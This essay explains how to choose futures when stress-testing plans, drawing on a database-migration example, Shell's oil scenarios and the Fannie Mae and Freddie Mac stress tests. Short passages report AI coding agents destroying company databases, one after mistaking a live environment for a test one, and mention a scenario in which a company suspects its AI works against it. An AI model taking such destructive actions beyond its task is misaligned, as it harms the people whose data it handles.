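# Choosing which futures to test when stress-testing an agent's plan

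## Testing a plan against chosen futures

Stress-testing a plan means running it through a model of the world under several possible futures before anyone carries it out. Companies do this with their strategies, banks with their balance sheets, water agencies with their investment schedules, and engineers with self-driving cars and the software that keeps aircraft apart. The method also applies to AI agents, which are programs that take a series of actions to complete a task.

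A plan is a course of action, or a rule for choosing actions, that its owner fixes before the test begins. A future (or scenario) is one complete setting of everything the plan does not control, such as the weather, the state of a network or the price of oil. The model takes a plan $x$ and a future $s$ and returns an outcome $f(x, s)$, such as a cost or the number of hours without service.

The scenario space is all the futures that the model can express. It is nearly always too big to run in full. For example, ten conditions with ten settings each give ten billion futures. Testers therefore run a selection, called the scenario set. The space may contain a failure region, the futures in which the plan misses its goal. A test reveals that region only where the scenario set overlaps it. Branch comparison means running two or more plans through the same futures and comparing the outcomes.

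An anticipated risk is a way of failing that the testers had in mind when they chose the set of futures. An unanticipated risk is one that no tester had in mind, though the scenario space may still contain it. If the set covers only anticipated risks, a plan can pass every test and later fail for some other reason. Testing against such a set can also rank two plans in the wrong order, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

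### Moving a database overnight

Suppose an agent has to move a company's database overnight. Plan A changes the live database in place and relies on last night's backup if something goes wrong. Plan B makes a copy, changes the copy, checks it, and only then switches the service over. Plan B is slower and interrupts service for two hours even when everything works. The table gives the hours of lost service under each plan in each future, along with each plan's regret, which is how much worse it did in that future than the better of the two plans.

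| Future | Probability | Loss, A | Loss, B | Regret, A | Regret, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal night | 0.90 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Slow network | 0.06 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Full disk | 0.03 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Backup silently corrupt, and the change fails | 0.01 | 500 | 8 | 492 | 0 |

A wins on a normal night, with a slow network and with a full disk. The expected loss, which is each loss multiplied by its probability and then added up, nevertheless favours B:

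$$E[A] = 0.90(0) + 0.06(1) + 0.03(3) + 0.01(500) = 5.15$$

$$E[B] = 0.90(2) + 0.06(4) + 0.03(6) + 0.01(8) = 2.30$$

The corrupt backup, which happens one night in a hundred, accounts for 5 of A's 5.15 hours. A tester who left it out, and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to one, would get 0.15 hours for A and 2.24 for B, and would find A better in every run.

Something close to the corrupt backup happened to GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) traces the outage to an accidental removal of data from the main database server. InfoQ (2017) reported that when engineers turned to the backups, they found that the regular ones had not been working and the copies in cloud storage were empty. *SQL Server DBA’s Guide to the Gitlab Outage* (2017) describes the regular backups as "failing silently". The site was back after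 roughly 18 hours, and it would have lost more data if an engineer had not happened to take a snapshot six hours before the deletion. AI agents have since caused accidents too, and Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported that the coding agent Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds.

### Expected loss, worst case and regret

Expected loss is one of many ways to reduce a row of outcomes to a single number. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) divide such measures into three steps in *Robustness Metrics*. An analyst first decides whether to use the raw outcomes, the regrets, or a pass or fail against a threshold. The analyst then picks which futures count (all of them, only the worst, or some percentile) and finally combines the remaining values, usually by averaging.

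The worst-case rule, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, compares plans only by their largest loss. B wins because its largest loss is 8 hours and A's is 500. Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. B wins again, with a largest regret of 3 hours against 492 for A. Without the corrupt backup in the set, the worst cases become 3 hours for A and 6 for B, and the largest regrets become 0 and 3. A then wins under both rules, because even a cautious rule can't protect against a future that nobody tested.

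Even running the corrupt-backup night may not be enough. Suppose the company tolerates up to four hours of lost service and scores each plan by how often it stays within that limit. A stays within it on 99% of nights and B on 96%, so A scores higher despite losing 500 hours on the corrupt-backup night. This happens because a pass-or-fail score treats 500 hours and 6 hours as the same failure. McPhail and colleagues note more generally that different measures can rank the same plans differently.

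The 0.01 probability of a corrupt backup is the least reliable number in the table. A company can count its slow networks and full disks, but not the backups that are corrupt without anyone knowing. The estimate matters because, if the other three futures keep their proportions, A has the lower expected loss whenever the corrupt-backup night is rarer than about 1 in 236. Two competent engineers could easily give estimates on opposite sides of that threshold.

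*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) uses the term deep uncertainty for decisions in which the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the model that links actions to consequences or the likelihood of future events. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement over how to value the outcomes. Robust decision making, the method Lempert and colleagues describe, deals with this uncertainty by running a plan through hundreds or thousands of futures to find where it fails.

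Worst case and regret need no probabilities, which is much of their appeal under deep uncertainty. But without probabilities, they don't distinguish unlikely dangers from likely ones. B would win on worst case even if the corrupt-backup night came once in a billion years, and a tester could make any plan fail by adding a meteorite strike. So whichever measure they use, testers have to judge plausibility when deciding which futures to include.

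### How many random draws a rare future needs

Suppose the 0.01 is right and the tester, with no particular danger in mind, draws nights at random from the four futures. The chance that a single draw misses the corrupt backup is 0.99, so the chance that 100 independent draws all miss it is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

More than a third of such tests would never show the tester the only future in which A loses. To have a 95% chance of at least one sighting, the number of draws $n$ must satisfy

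$$1 - 0.99^{n} \ge 0.95, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

which means 299 draws. As a rule of thumb the answer is 3 divided by the probability, so a one-in-ten-thousand event needs about 30,000 draws.

A sample that includes the corrupt backup can still favour the wrong plan. If the corrupt backup turns up exactly once in 299 draws, B saves 492 hours on that night but loses at least 2 hours on each of the other 298, or at least 596 in all, so A still has the better average. The chance of drawing no corrupt backup is 5% and the chance of drawing exactly one is 15%, so a tester who drew 299 nights and compared averages would have a one-in-five chance of picking the wrong plan. A tester who looked at the individual runs would do better, since a three-week outage is hard to overlook in a list.

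### Giving both plans the same night

Branch comparison is fair only if both plans meet the same outside events. If A happens to get the quiet nights and B the slow networks, the comparison measures luck. Simulation researchers call the remedy common random numbers: the same random draws drive both simulations. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, explain the benefit with the formula for the variance of a difference,

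$$\mathrm{Var}[A - B] = \mathrm{Var}[A] + \mathrm{Var}[B] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[A, B].$$

The covariance is zero when the two plans get separate draws. It is positive when they share draws and tend to do badly on the same nights, which reduces the noise in the comparison. In the database example, sharing nights cuts the variance of the difference from 0.98 to 0.08, about twelvefold, if the corrupt backup is left out. With the corrupt backup included, the cut is only about 2%, because the single 500-hour loss accounts for most of the variance. Shared draws make the comparison more precise for the futures the tester ran, but they don't help the tester include a rare one. If anything, they make the mistake more convincing, since a tester who has missed the corrupt backup sees A beat B by two or three hours in every pair, with hardly any scatter.

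The usual way to share draws is to start both simulations from the same seed, the number that determines a computer's whole sequence of pseudorandom numbers, but the same event can still get a different draw in each simulation. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, illustrate this with a model of two people and an infection. Without a vaccine, the first random number results in person 1 being infected, the second sets how long that infection incubates, and the third determines whether person 2 falls ill. If person 1 is vaccinated, the first number no longer leads to an infection, so the program skips the incubation step and uses the second number for person 2 instead of the third. Person 1's vaccine can therefore change whether person 2 falls ill, although nothing in the model connects them. Plan B's extra copying step could change the draws for the rest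 of the night in the same way.

The errors can be large enough to reverse a result. In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) simulated an HIV prevention programme with 500 pairs of runs. Under the usual shared seed, continuing the programme seemed to cause extra infections in a significant number of pairs. When they matched the draws event by event, very few such pairs remained. In a second simulation, of a treatment against bleeding after childbirth that reached 10% of mothers, matching gave the same precision on maternal deaths with 38 times fewer runs. At 90% coverage, matching needed only three times fewer runs, because a large effect is easy to distinguish from the noise even without matching.

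Buffalo and colleagues fix this by computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, so that "person 2, infection" gets the same number whatever happened earlier. Someone then has to decide which events count as the same in both branches. In their example, a patient has a clinic appointment, and under one policy a different health worker turns up. If the random number for infection is labelled by the appointment, it carries over to the new worker. If it is labelled by the pair of people, it does not carry over, and that encounter has no counterpart to compare with. Buffalo and colleagues call this a modelling choice that no program can make automatically, which seems right.

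Shared draws can also make a comparison noisier. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* reports experiments with a typical inventory model in which the same inputs pushed the results of competing policies in opposite directions, making their covariance negative. Glasserman and Yao advise checking what happens when events change order between the two simulations.

An AI agent adds another source of luck, because a language model picks its words partly at random. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) applies the same principle by giving the compared models the same source of randomness. On benchmark tests, this led to the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples. In head-to-head comparisons, it changed the win rates, so part of a model's apparent lead may be due to chance.

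### When other actors respond

The outside events so far have involved things like disks and networks, whose behavior does not depend on which plan is running. Other people react to the plan, so when they are involved, "the same events" can no longer mean the same sequence of happenings.

One way to test driving software is to replay recorded traffic around it, but the recorded drivers were reacting to the car that was there at the time. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave that car a different path, such as a lane change or an earlier stop, and left every other vehicle on its recorded course. The car collided with at least one of them in 83.46% of 2,636 scenarios. Zhang and colleagues had picked the scenarios to force a reaction, so the figure does not estimate how often replay fails in ordinary driving, but it does show that a recording stops being a usable future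 once the plan departs from what the recorded car did. Even so, according to *nuPlan-R* (2025), existing benchmarks for driving software mostly rely on traffic that does not react at all or that follows a simple rule.

The solution is to keep each actor's rule for responding the same across plans and let the responses differ. In the database example, the future might include an on-call engineer who stops any job that sets off an alarm. Under the same rule, the engineer may step in under A but not under B. The rule is a guess, and it can bias the comparison. Assuming that the engineer always notices trouble within ten minutes, for example, will make A look better than it should, because A's failures are the ones that need to be caught early.

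### Three reasons for missing a risk

A test can miss a risk because it never drew a future that the model could produce, as happens in the 37% of 100-draw tests that never show the corrupt backup. Drawing more futures helps, and so does choosing them more cleverly. Both may also reveal failures nobody anticipated, provided the model can produce them.

Running more draws does not help when the simulation cannot represent the future in question. A simulation that records a backup only as "done" or "not done" cannot represent one that finished but is worthless. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported a case in which the AI model Claude Opus 5 mistook a working environment for a test one and destroyed the database; backups recovered only part of the data. A simulator that always connects the agent to the database it believes it is using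 could run ten million nights without producing that accident. Someone has to change the simulator, and they need some reason to suspect that it is missing something.

Testers can also run the right future and miss the harm because their outcome measure leaves it out. GitLab's accident would score about 18 if measured in hours of lost service. But the company also permanently lost changes that users had made between 17:20 and midnight, affecting by its own estimate around 5,000 projects and 5,000 comments, and a count of hours leaves out that loss. By the same measure, a database plan that restored service in an hour but lost a day's orders would beat B on a normal night. This is probably the easiest of these gaps to close, since the evidence may already be in the simulation's output, but only if the simulation tracks records as well as time.

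### Four ways of choosing futures

People can write futures by hand, drawing on experience and arguments about what might happen. They can sample them at random from the settings the model allows. They can search for failures with an algorithm that learns from each run where the plan is likely to do worse. Or they can list conditions and combinations of conditions, then choose futures until each item on the list has been tested. Test coverage is the share of the list completed so far.

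Each of these methods would have trouble with the corrupt backup. An engineer would quickly list it if they remembered GitLab, but otherwise might never think of it. Random sampling needs those 299 draws. A search has little to guide it, because A's loss stays at zero until the change fails and the backup is corrupt on the same night, and then jumps to 500 hours. A coverage list with "corrupt backup" as a single item has much the same weakness, since a night when the backup is corrupt but the change succeeds is enough to tick it off.

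## Scenarios written by experts: Shell and the oil shock

In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell wrote the most famous expert-written scenarios, which described a coming oil crisis. In October 1973 the oil-exporting countries cut production and raised prices, and the price of oil quadrupled. Other companies then took up Shell's method, known as scenario planning.

### What Shell's planners wrote

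Much of this account comes from Pierre Wack, the economist who led Shell's scenario work. Wack (1985) writes in *Scenarios* that Shell had planned since 1965 with a system that looked six years ahead and assumed more of the same. Before Shell wrote its famous scenarios, two longer-range studies concluded that spare oil capacity would soon run out and that the Gulf countries would hold back production.

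In 1971 the team wrote four scenarios. One continued existing trends. In another, the exporting countries tripled their tax on each barrel. The third had slow economic growth, and in the fourth coal and nuclear power partly replaced oil. Wack thought the scenarios covered a wide range and were each consistent, but Shell's top managers could not base any decision on them.

The planners next asked what each exporting country would want. Iran's reserves would start to shrink within about five years, so Iran would gain more by raising prices than by pumping faster. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, and oil in the ground would hold its value better than money in a bank. They concluded that no exporter had both the oil to meet rising demand and a use for all the income.

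In September 1972 the team presented six futures in two families. In the A family, supply broke down around 1975, when the agreement that set the exporters' share was due for renegotiation. The three A futures differed in whether private companies, governments or nobody solved the problem. In the B family there was enough oil. One B future required what the planners called three miracles: huge discoveries everywhere, exporters willing to pump as much as their customers wanted, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the reserves needed. For four independent provinces, the chance that all would do so is $0.3^4$, or less than 1%.

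The planners included the B futures mainly to discredit the managers' existing view, and Wack says they won top management's attention for that reason. That may be good persuasion, but it is an odd way to test a plan. A plan suited to plentiful oil would hardly be judged fairly if the planners had written the futures with plentiful oil to look absurd.

Shell asked its larger refining and marketing companies to test their strategies against two of the A futures, and to check them against a B future in which the world muddled through. Wack estimated that in the following months, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on what they had learned.

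For 1973 the team made the crisis its expected case and added two "phantom" futures in which it came 5 or 15 years late. The team used the phantoms to measure Shell's regret if it prepared too early, much like the regret columns in the database example. Wack writes that the events of October convinced any managers who still had doubts.

### What the records support

Michael Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, later reviewed its scenario books. Jefferson (2022) reports in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* that the highest price in the January 1973 book was $6.15 a barrel. Before joining, he had told Shell's chairman to expect $10 to $12, and he writes that the actual rise matched his expectations. The planners got the direction and cause right, but their highest price was a little over half the actual one, and they expected the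 crisis two years too late. A refinery plan that survived a test at $6.15 might have failed at $11.

Jefferson also recalls that many at Shell, including colleagues on the scenario team, wrongly expected the exporters to have serious trouble reinvesting their new income. He and Wack disagree about when the project's best-known image, a canoeist who hears rapids around the bend, was first used. Wack places the rapids in the 1973 scenarios, while Jefferson says the term first appeared in a book from October 1974, a year after the shock.

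The claims about money are harder to assess. Shell (2013) credits the 1973 scenarios with gains "running into the billions of dollars" from refineries and other installations that it sold or did not replace. Mind Tools, a management-training site, repeats the popular claim that Shell rose from seventh to second most profitable oil company within a year. Crediting the scenarios with either gain requires some idea of what Shell would have done without them.

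Historians disagree about how much the scenarios influenced Shell. In *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, Fosbrook (2017) argues that the method gained its legitimacy through the business of selling "thought leaders" to companies. In *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, Turnbull (2022) reports that Fosbrook also doubts whether the scenarios affected Shell's operations. Turnbull welcomes most of this criticism but finds evidence in Wack's papers that the forecasts influenced the company.

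Turnbull notes that oil companies besides Shell also warned governments about shortages, and Jenny Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) mentions a BP study from around 1967 that foresaw the exporters restricting supply. This weakens the case that Shell's particular method explains its foresight.

The scenario work also led Shell into a bad investment. The 1971 futures included one with much more coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of a nuclear reactor business, Gulf General Atomic. Jefferson writes that the former head of planning traced Shell's coal and nuclear investments directly to the scenario team. Shell left the reactor business in 1981 after concluding it could not build the reactor profitably.

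Even if the oil scenarios had been perfect, one success would be weak evidence, because people remember the company that got it right. Suppose 20 companies each write a few futures, and each set has a 10% chance of including the next big shock by luck. The chance that at least one company looks brilliant is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

A fair assessment of Shell's scenarios would also count what they missed. Vecchiato (2019), in *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment*, followed Shell's ventures in Russia from 1994 to 2016 and found that its scenarios had failed to foresee some major changes. They also missed the coronavirus pandemic, according to E&E News' *An oil giant predicted future warming — but missed the virus*. Defenders reply that Shell's scenarios have "never really been about predicting the future", as an article in the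 Harvard Business Review (2013) put it. This defence is reasonable, but anyone who accepts it can't also cite the oil shock as proof that the method works.

### Four stories from two uncertainties

To write scenarios today, planners usually start with a decision, such as whether to build a refinery in France. They list the forces that could affect it, perhaps economic growth, competing fuels, regulation and the supply of crude oil. They pick the two that seem both important and most uncertain and give each two settings, which produces a grid of four futures. They write a story for each future and ask how the plan would do in it. If the plan fails in one of the stories, they change it or prepare a fallback.

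Wack had worked with such a grid at Shell's French subsidiary before he moved to London. One axis was whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and the other was whether France would open up its oil market, which favoured national companies. He found the results obvious and of little help with decisions. The grid also left out interruptions to the crude oil supply, so a refinery plan could have passed in all four futures and still been in trouble by the end of 1973.

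A third factor with two settings would double the number of futures to eight, but planners stay with about four because managers have to absorb the stories. Wack later called his set of six "far too many". Four futures can still vary all three factors if they don't have to form a grid. The table compares such a set with the French grid, which holds crude supply steady.

| | Gas | French oil market | Crude supply |
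|---|---|---|---|
| Grid 1 | Plentiful | Opened | Steady |
| Grid 2 | Plentiful | Unchanged | Steady |
| Grid 3 | Scarce | Opened | Steady |
| Grid 4 | Scarce | Unchanged | Steady |
| Spread 1 | Plentiful | Opened | Steady |
| Spread 2 | Plentiful | Unchanged | Cut |
| Spread 3 | Scarce | Opened | Cut |
| Spread 4 | Scarce | Unchanged | Steady |

One way to measure diversity is to count the factors on which two futures differ. Pairs of futures in the grid differ on 1.33 factors on average, while every pair in the spread set differs on two. The spread set also contains every combination of settings for any two factors exactly once. If the refinery fails whenever gas is plentiful and crude supply is cut, testing the second future in the spread set will reveal the failure, but testing the whole grid won't. If the failure also depends on the third factor, the spread set may miss it, because the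 set includes only four of the eight possible futures.

*Systematic Exploration of Scenario Spaces* (Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues, 2016) presents a method, based on this idea, for finding the most diverse set of scenarios. Carlsen and colleagues applied it to the storylines behind the emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and found that the storylines were not as diverse as they could have been. Analysts can use the same idea to choose a few futures from thousands of simulated ones.

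### Checking that the parts fit together

A search for diversity may turn up combinations that make no sense, so planners also check whether the parts of each future fit together. In the method that Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, builds on, experts fill in a table of how strongly each setting of one factor favours or discourages each setting of another. Take a future $s$ in which each factor $k$ has the setting $s_k$, and write $w_{kj}(s_k, a)$ for how strongly that setting favours setting $a$ of factor $j$. The total support for setting $a$ is the sum over all the other factors:

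$$\text{support}_j(a) = \sum_{k \ne j} w_{kj}(s_k, a).$$

The future is consistent if every factor is in the setting with the most support, or tied for it.

This rule can reject futures that do happen. Suppose a high oil price weakens demand and a low price strengthens it, while strong demand raises the price and weak demand lowers it. A high price with strong demand fails the rule because a high price weakens demand. A high price with weak demand fails because weak demand lowers the price. The two low-price combinations fail for similar reasons, so the rule rejects all four. Yet a market that swings between boom and bust passes through every one of them.

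Ross cites earlier criticism that consistency rules can allow very few futures or none. His extension measures how far each inconsistent period is from consistency, rather than simply discarding it. It can also vary the table of influences, which the experts may have got wrong, to reveal futures that look rare under their central estimate. Ross cautions that the method is still structured expert judgement and that nobody should treat its output as a validated projection.

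### Not noticing what is missing

Neither a diversity check nor a consistency check adds a factor that nobody listed. People are also bad at noticing that a list is incomplete.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. One diagram, for a car that won't start, had six named branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated the share of failures under each branch, and those who saw the full diagram put 7.8% under "all other problems".

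A second group saw the diagram without the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. The first group had given those branches 39% in total, so "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%, but the second group gave it 14%. A third group saw the diagram without the other three named branches instead. They gave "all other problems" 22.7%, when it should have been 61.1%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

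People also judged a cause to be more important when the researchers split its branch into two. A risk register with five entries for hardware and one for human error could therefore draw attention to hardware only because of its layout.

A follow-up, *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994), tested three explanations for the error. The main one was that people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, which is harder when the cause is missing from the diagram. The error was worse when people were unsure which branch a cause belonged to. An "anything else?" line at the end of a scenario workshop is therefore unlikely to be enough, because by then the participants have spent hours looking at the list.

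### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a popular remedy, often called a premortem, people imagine that the plan has already failed and explain why. Supporters often cite an experiment in *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989) as showing that this makes people 30% better at identifying the correct reasons for an outcome.

Mitchell and colleagues varied whether an event was in the past or the future, and whether it was certain or only possible. Placing it in the past made little difference, but people who were told it was certain gave longer explanations with more concrete events. The experiment did not test whether the reasons people gave were correct.

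A premortem still seems worth an hour, because a concrete story about a corrupt backup is easier to turn into a test than a general worry about data loss. But the people who wrote the plan also write the stories, so they will probably miss any cause that none of them knows about.

### Whether scenarios change experts' judgment

Wack wanted his scenarios to change how managers saw the world. Few experiments have tested whether scenarios do this, and the early ones conflict. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes two of them. In Schoemaker's 1993 study, which had no control group, business students gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, suggesting lower confidence. In a 1996 study by Kuhn and Sniezek, psychology students who used scenarios became more confident than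 a control group.

Phadnis and colleagues ran three workshops with people who plan or use American freight transport. Each expert studied one of three or four futures and judged a list of possible investments, such as roads and ports, in that future. The groups then met to compare the futures and discuss which investments did well across them. The experts gave their recommendations before the workshop, after studying their own future and, in the last round, after seeing all the futures.

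By the end, 55% of the judgments at a state transport department had changed, as had 70% at a seaport. Average confidence at the port rose only from 0.811 to 0.814. There was no control group, so it is hard to know how much of the change in judgments came from the scenarios, since people often answer differently when asked the same question twice in a week.

The direction of the changes is more informative. At the port, after the experts worked with a single future, 63% of the changed judgments about investments useful in that future became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgments. Of the changed judgments about investments wasteful in that future, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. The group's own votes decided which investments counted as useful, so some of this pattern may only show that the experts' judgments were consistent with their votes. Still,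 it suggests that the choice of future can influence which plan the experts prefer.

In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose between funding specific projects and more flexible ways of investing. Specific projects, the least flexible option, fell from 65% to 50% of recommendations after the experts had seen all the futures. Flexibility may help with unanticipated risks because it leaves room to react, but it also has drawbacks. The study did not follow the investments to see whether the flexible ones did better.

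### Writing out one future for an AI policy

A recent version of the method comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the arrival of very powerful AI. The group's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) asks anyone with a policy proposal to write a plausible future in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step the writer asks what happens next and whether every government and company is acting on its incentives, much as Wack's team had asked about Iran and Saudi Arabia.

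The group found a gap in its own plan this way. In its story, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development, but much of the technology for checking that both sides kept the agreement did not yet exist. The group then added a crash programme to develop it. In another example, the group takes a law that makes AI companies liable for harm and places it in the world of *AI 2027*. In that world, a company suspects that its most powerful system may be working against it, but a Chinese rival is two months behind. The law has little effect on what the company does next.

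The AI Futures Project concedes that scenarios have four drawbacks. Readers can get stuck on details that don't matter, and a story takes longer to read than a list of principles. Writers may become more confident while still confused about the parts they glossed over. People also attach too much weight to the one future they have described, partly because a vivid future seems more likely, and the group considers this perhaps the largest drawback.

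The test is also lenient by design, because the writer looks for a future in which the plan works. Success shows only that at least one such future exists. The group accepts this and calls the exercise a minimum bar. It plans to write many futures with different starting conditions and says that policies should also work in other plausible worlds. A stress test would also run rival policies through the same futures, including some written by people who expect the policy to fail.

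### Scenarios written by language models

Language models can now write hundreds of such stories in minutes, which removes one reason for stopping at four. Ross's example, a path to lower carbon emissions, already uses data from panels of experts simulated by AI. But stories written by the same model are not independent attempts to think of what could go wrong.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that language models repeat themselves on open-ended requests and that different models often give similar answers. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and most of the rest to a weaver. The study did not ask for scenarios to stress-test a plan, and a detailed prompt for those might produce more variety. If the same pattern holds for such scenarios, adding a second model would help less than it seems.

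To check this for their own plan, testers can group the generated futures by cause of failure instead of counting them. If 80 out of 100 futures for the overnight database move involve a slow network or a full disk, the model has mostly changed incidental details. Testers could also ask for futures in which a listed cause is impossible, or give different models different incident reports to start from. These steps should produce more variety, but someone still has to judge whether a strange future is plausible enough to test.

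## Scenarios set by regulators: Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

At first, most of Shell's managers ignored their planners' scenarios, but a bank can't ignore its regulator's, because the bank's results in those scenarios help determine how much capital it must hold. Capital is money from a company's owners rather than its lenders, and losses use it up first.

Between 2002 and 2008, an American regulator ran a stress test every quarter on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them against default. In June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. In all 24 quarters, both reported far more capital than the test required. On 6 September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into them.

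In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) rebuilt a large part of the test to find out why it gave no warning. They qualify the 24 passes by noting that Fannie Mae later had to correct its accounts. Under the corrected figures, the company was almost exactly at the test's requirement in 2003 and below a separate, simpler minimum in 2002 and 2003.

### How the test worked

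A 1992 law created the regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to build the test. Each company had to hold enough capital to survive ten bad years, plus 30% more to cover mismanagement and operational failures.

The law also required OFHEO to identify its bad years by finding the worst losses on loans made over at least two consecutive years in neighbouring states that together had at least 5% of the American population. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. For house prices, it used the record of the West South Central region, an oil-producing part of the country, from 1984 to 1993.

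Every quarter, OFHEO applied a statistical model to the mortgages on the companies' books. The model estimated how many borrowers would default and how many would repay early in each of the next 40 quarters. OFHEO then set the expected losses against the fees the companies would earn. It did this once with interest rates rising sharply and once with rates falling sharply, and based the requirement on the worse result.

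Basing a stress test on a real bust is attractive because nobody can call the scenario impossible. Observers thought highly of the test. In a 2002 paper that Fannie Mae published, Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded that if the companies met the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero".

### House prices that rose first

House prices fell 11% from peak to trough in OFHEO's scenario, but almost 18% nationally in the bust that began at the end of 2006. The scenario's timing was also lenient, because prices rose 2% over the first ten quarters before falling.

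A made-up example shows how much this helped. Someone buys a house for $200,000 with a loan of $180,000. In OFHEO's scenario, the house first rises to $204,000 and then loses 11%, which leaves it worth about $181,600. The owner could sell at that price and still repay the full $180,000. If the price instead falls 18% straight away, the house is worth $164,000, which is $16,000 less than the loan. Individual houses do better or worse than the average, and OFHEO's model allowed for this. Loans are also most likely to default in their first few years, when prices in the scenario were rising.

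Frame and colleagues think the companies failed despite the test partly because it used a milder price fall than the real one, but they don't condemn the test for this. Making the scenario so harsh that the companies could never fail might cost more than the added stability is worth. A national fall of 18% also had no precedent in the price indices, and the credit rating agencies hadn't expected it either.

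This seems right, because reality will sometimes be worse than any scenario short of the worst imaginable. If a regulator prepares for everything up to a one-in-fifty-year bust, the chance of a worse one within ten years is still $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. The early rise in prices is harder to excuse, because OFHEO could have known that new loans are fragile without foreseeing 2007. Frame and colleagues do criticise that choice.

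### A default model that never changed

OFHEO estimated its default model from loans made between 1979 and 1997. It never re-estimated the model, although lending practices changed a great deal while the test was in force.

To check the model separately from the scenario, Frame and colleagues gave it the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred, so any remaining error had to come from the model. Defaults were still four to five times what it predicted. For the end of 2007, it predicted that about 0.5% of the loans would default over two years, and about 2.0% did. In 2008 the prediction was still about 0.5%, but the actual figure was 2.5%.

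Frame and colleagues then re-estimated the same model every quarter, using the latest seven years of data. This alone cut the errors after 2006 by about half. The updated model gave much more weight to small down payments. Borrowing more than 90% of a home's price made default about four times as likely as borrowing less than 60% in data from before 2000, and 16 times as likely by the end of 2008.

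In a third version they added credit scores, missing income documents, local unemployment and county-level house prices. The last two helped most. This version predicted the steep rise in defaults in 2006 and 2007, then predicted too many defaults from 2008 to 2010. OFHEO did not have credit scores when it first built the model, but it could have added them later.

### Separating scenario error from model error

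Frame and colleagues then reran the ten-year test with each version of the model, using both OFHEO's house prices and actual prices from the end of 2006 onward. They could do this only for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. The table shows when the estimated loss first exceeded 0.45% of the loans, the legal minimum capital for guarantees.

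| Default model | With OFHEO's house prices | With actual house prices |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier |
| Re-estimated, with added factors | Near the end of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

The original test would have given a warning in the same quarter that the government took over the companies. Correcting only the scenario makes the warning come three quarters earlier, and correcting only the model does about the same. Correcting both makes it come two years earlier, which is more than the two separate gains combined. A plausible reason is that the errors multiply. A deeper fall in house prices leaves more borrowers owing more than their homes are worth, and the corrected model gives each of those borrowers a higher chance of default.

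The model error was the more serious failing because OFHEO could have re-estimated its model with data available at the time, whereas nobody could have known the actual path of house prices in 2006. The error was also large. With OFHEO's own house prices, the estimated loss was 0.51% of the loans when the government took over under the original model, 1.70% under the re-estimated model, and about 3.70% under the version with added factors.

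A harsher scenario is therefore only as useful as the model used to predict its outcome. In early 2007, a tester who put an 18% fall into the original model would still have seen the companies pass.

### Loans the companies had not yet bought

Even the best rerun showed few problems before 2006. Taken literally, the reruns mean that the companies could have survived the same bust two years earlier with no capital. Frame and colleagues find this implausible and trace it to the test's "no new business" rule. The test covered only mortgages the companies already held or guaranteed, as if they would buy no more.

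Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept buying mortgages at the top of the market. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. A test run at the end of 2005 could not have included those loans, however steep a fall in house prices it assumed. The companies planned to keep buying mortgages, but OFHEO tested only the ones they had already bought.

Government auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave new loans out, because any assumption about them would be "inherently speculative". Assuming no new loans was also speculative, and it proved badly wrong. OFHEO could have run a few simple purchasing rules through the same futures, such as buying at the current pace, buying riskier loans to keep market share, or shrinking. This branch comparison would have tested decisions the companies still had to make.

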